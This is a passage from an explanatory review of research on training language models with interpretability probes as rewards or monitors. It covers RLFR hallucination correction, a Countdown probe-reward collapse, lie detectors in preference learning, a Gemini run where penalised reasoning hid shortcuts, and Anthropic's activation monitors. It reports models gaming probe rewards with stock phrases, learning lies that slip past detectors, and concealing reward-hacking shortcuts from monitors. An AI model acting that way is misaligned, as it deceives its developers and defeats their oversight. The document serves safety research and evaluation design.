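| Probe reads | Gradient passes through the probe | What can raise the score |
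|---|---|---|
| The model in training | yes | behaviour, wording, hidden states |
| The model in training | no | behaviour, wording, and hidden states by drift |
| A frozen copy | no | behaviour, wording |

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents training from changing how the probe scores a given text. But the copy's hidden states show how the original model represents the text, which may differ from how the trained model came to write it. The probe therefore works much like a text classifier. Even if the reward improves behaviour, we need a separate test on the trained model's own states to know whether the probe can still read them.

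### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, they applied their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use web search to check the claims in Gemma's long answers. They fitted one probe to find factual claims in the text and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives it again in a separate context and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes, also fitted to Gemini's grades, score the retractions and the corrections.

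Prasad and colleagues compute the reward by multiplying those scores by two ratings that the original Gemma gives in text, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. A correction that scores well on the probe but is hard to read therefore earns little. Computing the rewards over 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that having Gemini check everything would have cost about $344,000.

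On new prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which affected the claims that followed. About 13 points came from the corrections themselves, using the best of 32 attempts at each. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction.

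The headline figure therefore mostly reflects monitoring and correction at test time. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post about the work, reports that inserting corrections reduced later hallucinations by 24.9 points even when Gemma had not been trained with the reward. The 10 points are the best measure of how the reward changed ordinary behaviour. That change was a side effect, since training rewarded Gemma only for handling flagged claims and never for its original answers.

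This improvement doesn't seem to come from wording alone. Gemini counted the false claims, so a higher probe score alone would not have lowered the total. The trained model also made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not become vaguer. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. However, the evaluation used the same Gemini prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini consistently accepts some kind of false claim, training could reward such claims and the evaluation would miss them. Prasad and colleagues checked the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

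They also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. They used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with the original Gemma's hidden states and once with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same, though this was a single run. The two monitoring probes had to run on the trained model in every test. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims.

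After 360 steps of training, the reward probes were still usable, and Gemma learned to make better corrections more readily than it learned to write bad ones that scored well on the probes. The experiment doesn't support Goodfire's more general conclusion that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations, because the reward came from a frozen copy of the model and no change in the trained model's representations could have raised it. Prasad and colleagues make the narrower claim and say that further optimisation might change the outcome.

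The probes seem to find information that Gemma uses poorly. When Prasad and colleagues chose among 256 corrections, the ones picked by the probes succeeded nearly 15 points more often than the ones Gemma picked by grading them in writing. Goodfire suggests that a model may check facts in a part of the network that is poorly connected to its output. If so, the probes could decode whether a claim was true even though Gemma didn't fully use that information, and training may have strengthened the connection. Training could equally have made Gemma more cautious in general. Swapping the states that the monitoring probes read, before and after training, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

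### A correctness probe that stopped measuring correctness

A student project at Stanford shows how badly a probe reward can fail. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) worked with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on an arithmetic game called Countdown. The model must combine three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer, so the students could see exactly when the probe's score stopped matching the answer's correctness.

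They trained the model with rewards from this program. Then they fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the written reasoning, to predict whether the next answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.98 on new problems, and choosing the attempt it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Next they made the probe's score the only reward and trained for another 100 steps. The checking program gave 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a readable wrong one, but its scores no longer affected training.

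| Step | Probe's average score | Program's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 |

The program's score fell by 25 points while the probe's rose almost to its maximum. Accuracy on new problems dropped from 55.0% to 23.6%. In a second run, which started from a version of the model never trained on the program's rewards, it fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

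Much of the gain in the probe's score came from wording. In the second run, every solution contained at least three stock phrases associated with careful reasoning, such as "let me", "step by step" or a claim to have verified the result, compared with 15% of solutions when the program supplied the reward. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model once answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. The correlation between stock phrases and right answers was 0.32 in the model that supplied the probe's training data, and 0.03 after training on the probe's score.

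Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to the policy's "gradient access" to the probe, but this phrase is misleading because no gradient passed through the probe. The reward came from a copy of the model that they reloaded from the latest checkpoint every round, so drift in the hidden states could also affect the score. Running the original model over the final model's solutions would show how much of the rise in score came from the text alone. A permanently frozen copy would probably not have prevented the failure, since stock phrases would have affected its hidden states too.

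They also tested whether the probe's direction influenced the answers by adding it to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, at three strengths, and comparing the result with that of adding a random direction. The table gives accuracy before and after training on the probe's score.

| Strength | Before, probe direction | Before, random direction | After, probe direction | After, random direction |
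|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before the probe became the reward, its direction had no clear effect. Afterwards, at strength 1, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with this direction than with a random one. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training made an inert direction partly causal. A control direction that also predicted correctness but had not been part of the reward did no better than a random one.

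The evidence for this is weak. At strength 1, the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points compared with no intervention. Most of its 8.3-point advantage over the random direction arose because the random direction lowered accuracy. In the control experiment, on the same model and at the same strength, random directions gave 25.8% accuracy instead of 17.0%, a difference larger than that advantage. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure here, because a model that used an internal estimate of its own correctness might respond to a higher estimate by settling on its answer sooner, without finding a better equation.

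Even so, if the causal result holds, the probed direction gained influence over the answers during the same training that made the probe's readings wrong. The readout then failed the first condition for being "faithful", that it gives the right value, even though the model's answers depended more on the probed direction. As with concept bottlenecks, showing that a model uses a probed direction is not enough to trust the label on the probe.

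Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two safer ways of using the probe in training. One multiplied the probe's score by the program's, so a wrong answer could never get a reward above 0.1. The other used the probe only to choose which four of eight attempts to learn from, while the program still set the rewards. Neither caused a collapse. Accuracy was 1.5 to 2.8 points higher than with the program alone, but the gains were not statistically reliable when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted only one attempt per problem. Both methods need a program that can recognise right answers, and when one is available, there is much less reason to use a probe's score as a reward.

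The contrast with RLFR has several possible causes besides the choice of copy. Gemma was 24 times larger, Prasad and colleagues fitted their reward probes to examples of good and bad corrections, and their reward included separate ratings of the text. The Countdown probe was trained on a model whose right answers usually came in a particular style, so it had little chance to learn to separate correctness from style. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting the probe to solutions rewritten in neutral prose, but they have not tried this.

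### Lie detectors and the people who label answers

A probe can also affect training indirectly, by influencing which answers people prefer. In *preference learning*, labellers compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. Labellers who can't recognise a lie may well choose it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when a lie detector helps such labellers.

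They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The background mentions that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer denies any incident. The detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the examples. The probe always read the original model's hidden states, so the trained model could evade detection only by changing what it wrote.

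Simulated labellers gave a truthful answer 1 point, a lie that the detector missed 2 points, and a lie that it caught −1. They were more likely to choose answers with higher scores, and chose a missed lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The best strategy was therefore to lie without being caught, and the model could end up honest only if it failed to learn that strategy.

If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

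$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

which is more than the 1 point for honesty only when $t$ is below one third. Lying took over well above that level. With GRPO, a method in which the model tries out its own answers and learns from their scores, over 85% of answers were lies once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75%. In one model trained with a detector that caught 57%, 93% of the answers were lies. At that rate, indiscriminate lying would have averaged only 0.29 points. The model must have learned which lies would get past the detector.

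Three conditions favoured honesty. The first was a sensitive detector. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the GRPO model's answers were lies.

The training method also mattered. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, without having it generate new answers, and it kept the rate of lying below 25% for realistic detectors. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, for example, 15% of the answers were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the model couldn't learn to tailor its lies to the detector, so it lied about as often as the labels favoured lies, or at least closer to that rate. The low rate doesn't mean that DPO taught the model to value honesty.

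The last condition was a strong KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed one template that the probe misjudged, as it had the stock phrases in Countdown. The template began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

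Many of the successful lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Policies trained with GRPO lied more at the same detection rate when the model of the labellers' scores was more accurate. Cundy and Gleave warn that larger models may discover successful lies from fewer examples, although detectors also tend to be more accurate on larger models. The exact thresholds are therefore unlikely to carry over. The models also started out honest, which may have helped.

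### A penalty on written reasoning

Google saw a similar effect in text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Here a shortcut means gaming the grading of a task instead of solving it. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

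The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so the drop in mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning did not reflect better behaviour. The penalty probably caused the drop, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader.

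The 61% figure measures how often shortcut-related terms appeared, not how many shortcuts the model admitted to. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Most shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning, but a monitor that relied on vocabulary would have indicated that the problem was disappearing.

Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Penalising probe scores carries a similar risk, because in both cases the model can avoid the penalty by changing what the monitor reads instead of changing its behaviour. The parallel isn't exact, since reasoning is text that the model produces, and training can change that text without changing any probe's accuracy.

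### Whether to train on a readout

The main argument for keeping some readouts out of training is that a developer needs a measurement that training has not optimized. In the Countdown run, the reward rose almost to 1, which would look like success in any task without a program to check the answers. Goodfire favours using interpretability in training but also wants it to serve as a "test set" for behaviour, though a single probe can't fully serve both purposes.

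The argument for using readouts is strongest in the same tasks, because other rewards there may be worse. Labellers who can't recognise lies will reward them, and careful checking can cost far more than a developer will pay. Cundy and Gleave's results with sensitive detectors suggest that an imperfect probe can sometimes turn a harmful reward into a useful one. RLFR suggests the same for factual claims, though its effect on Gemma's unaided answers was modest.

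Keeping a readout out of training is also difficult. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving labellers an alarm based on a probe amounts to training on the probe. Choosing between checkpoints by their probe scores applies some of the same pressure, as does changing the training data until an alarm stops. All three methods favour models that score well on the probe, whatever the reason, even though none sends a gradient through it.

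The experiments so far support using probe rewards in limited circumstances, with other readouts and behavioural tests kept out of training. Cundy and Gleave recommend a held-out monitor. It should be a different probe trained on different data, since two probes fitted to the same Countdown solutions would probably reward the same stock phrases. The case for a frozen copy rests more on the argument about gradients than on direct evidence. RLFR and the Countdown project differ in too many ways to show what effect the choice of copy had. A useful experiment would train the same model on the same probe under each of the three arrangements in the table above.

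Anthropic is relying more on readouts as monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that its models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate hidden states into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

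*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes a hidden state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training improves both until the reconstruction is close. It changes only these two models, so it doesn't make the monitored model's states easier to describe.

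Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions, and they checked their findings with other methods.
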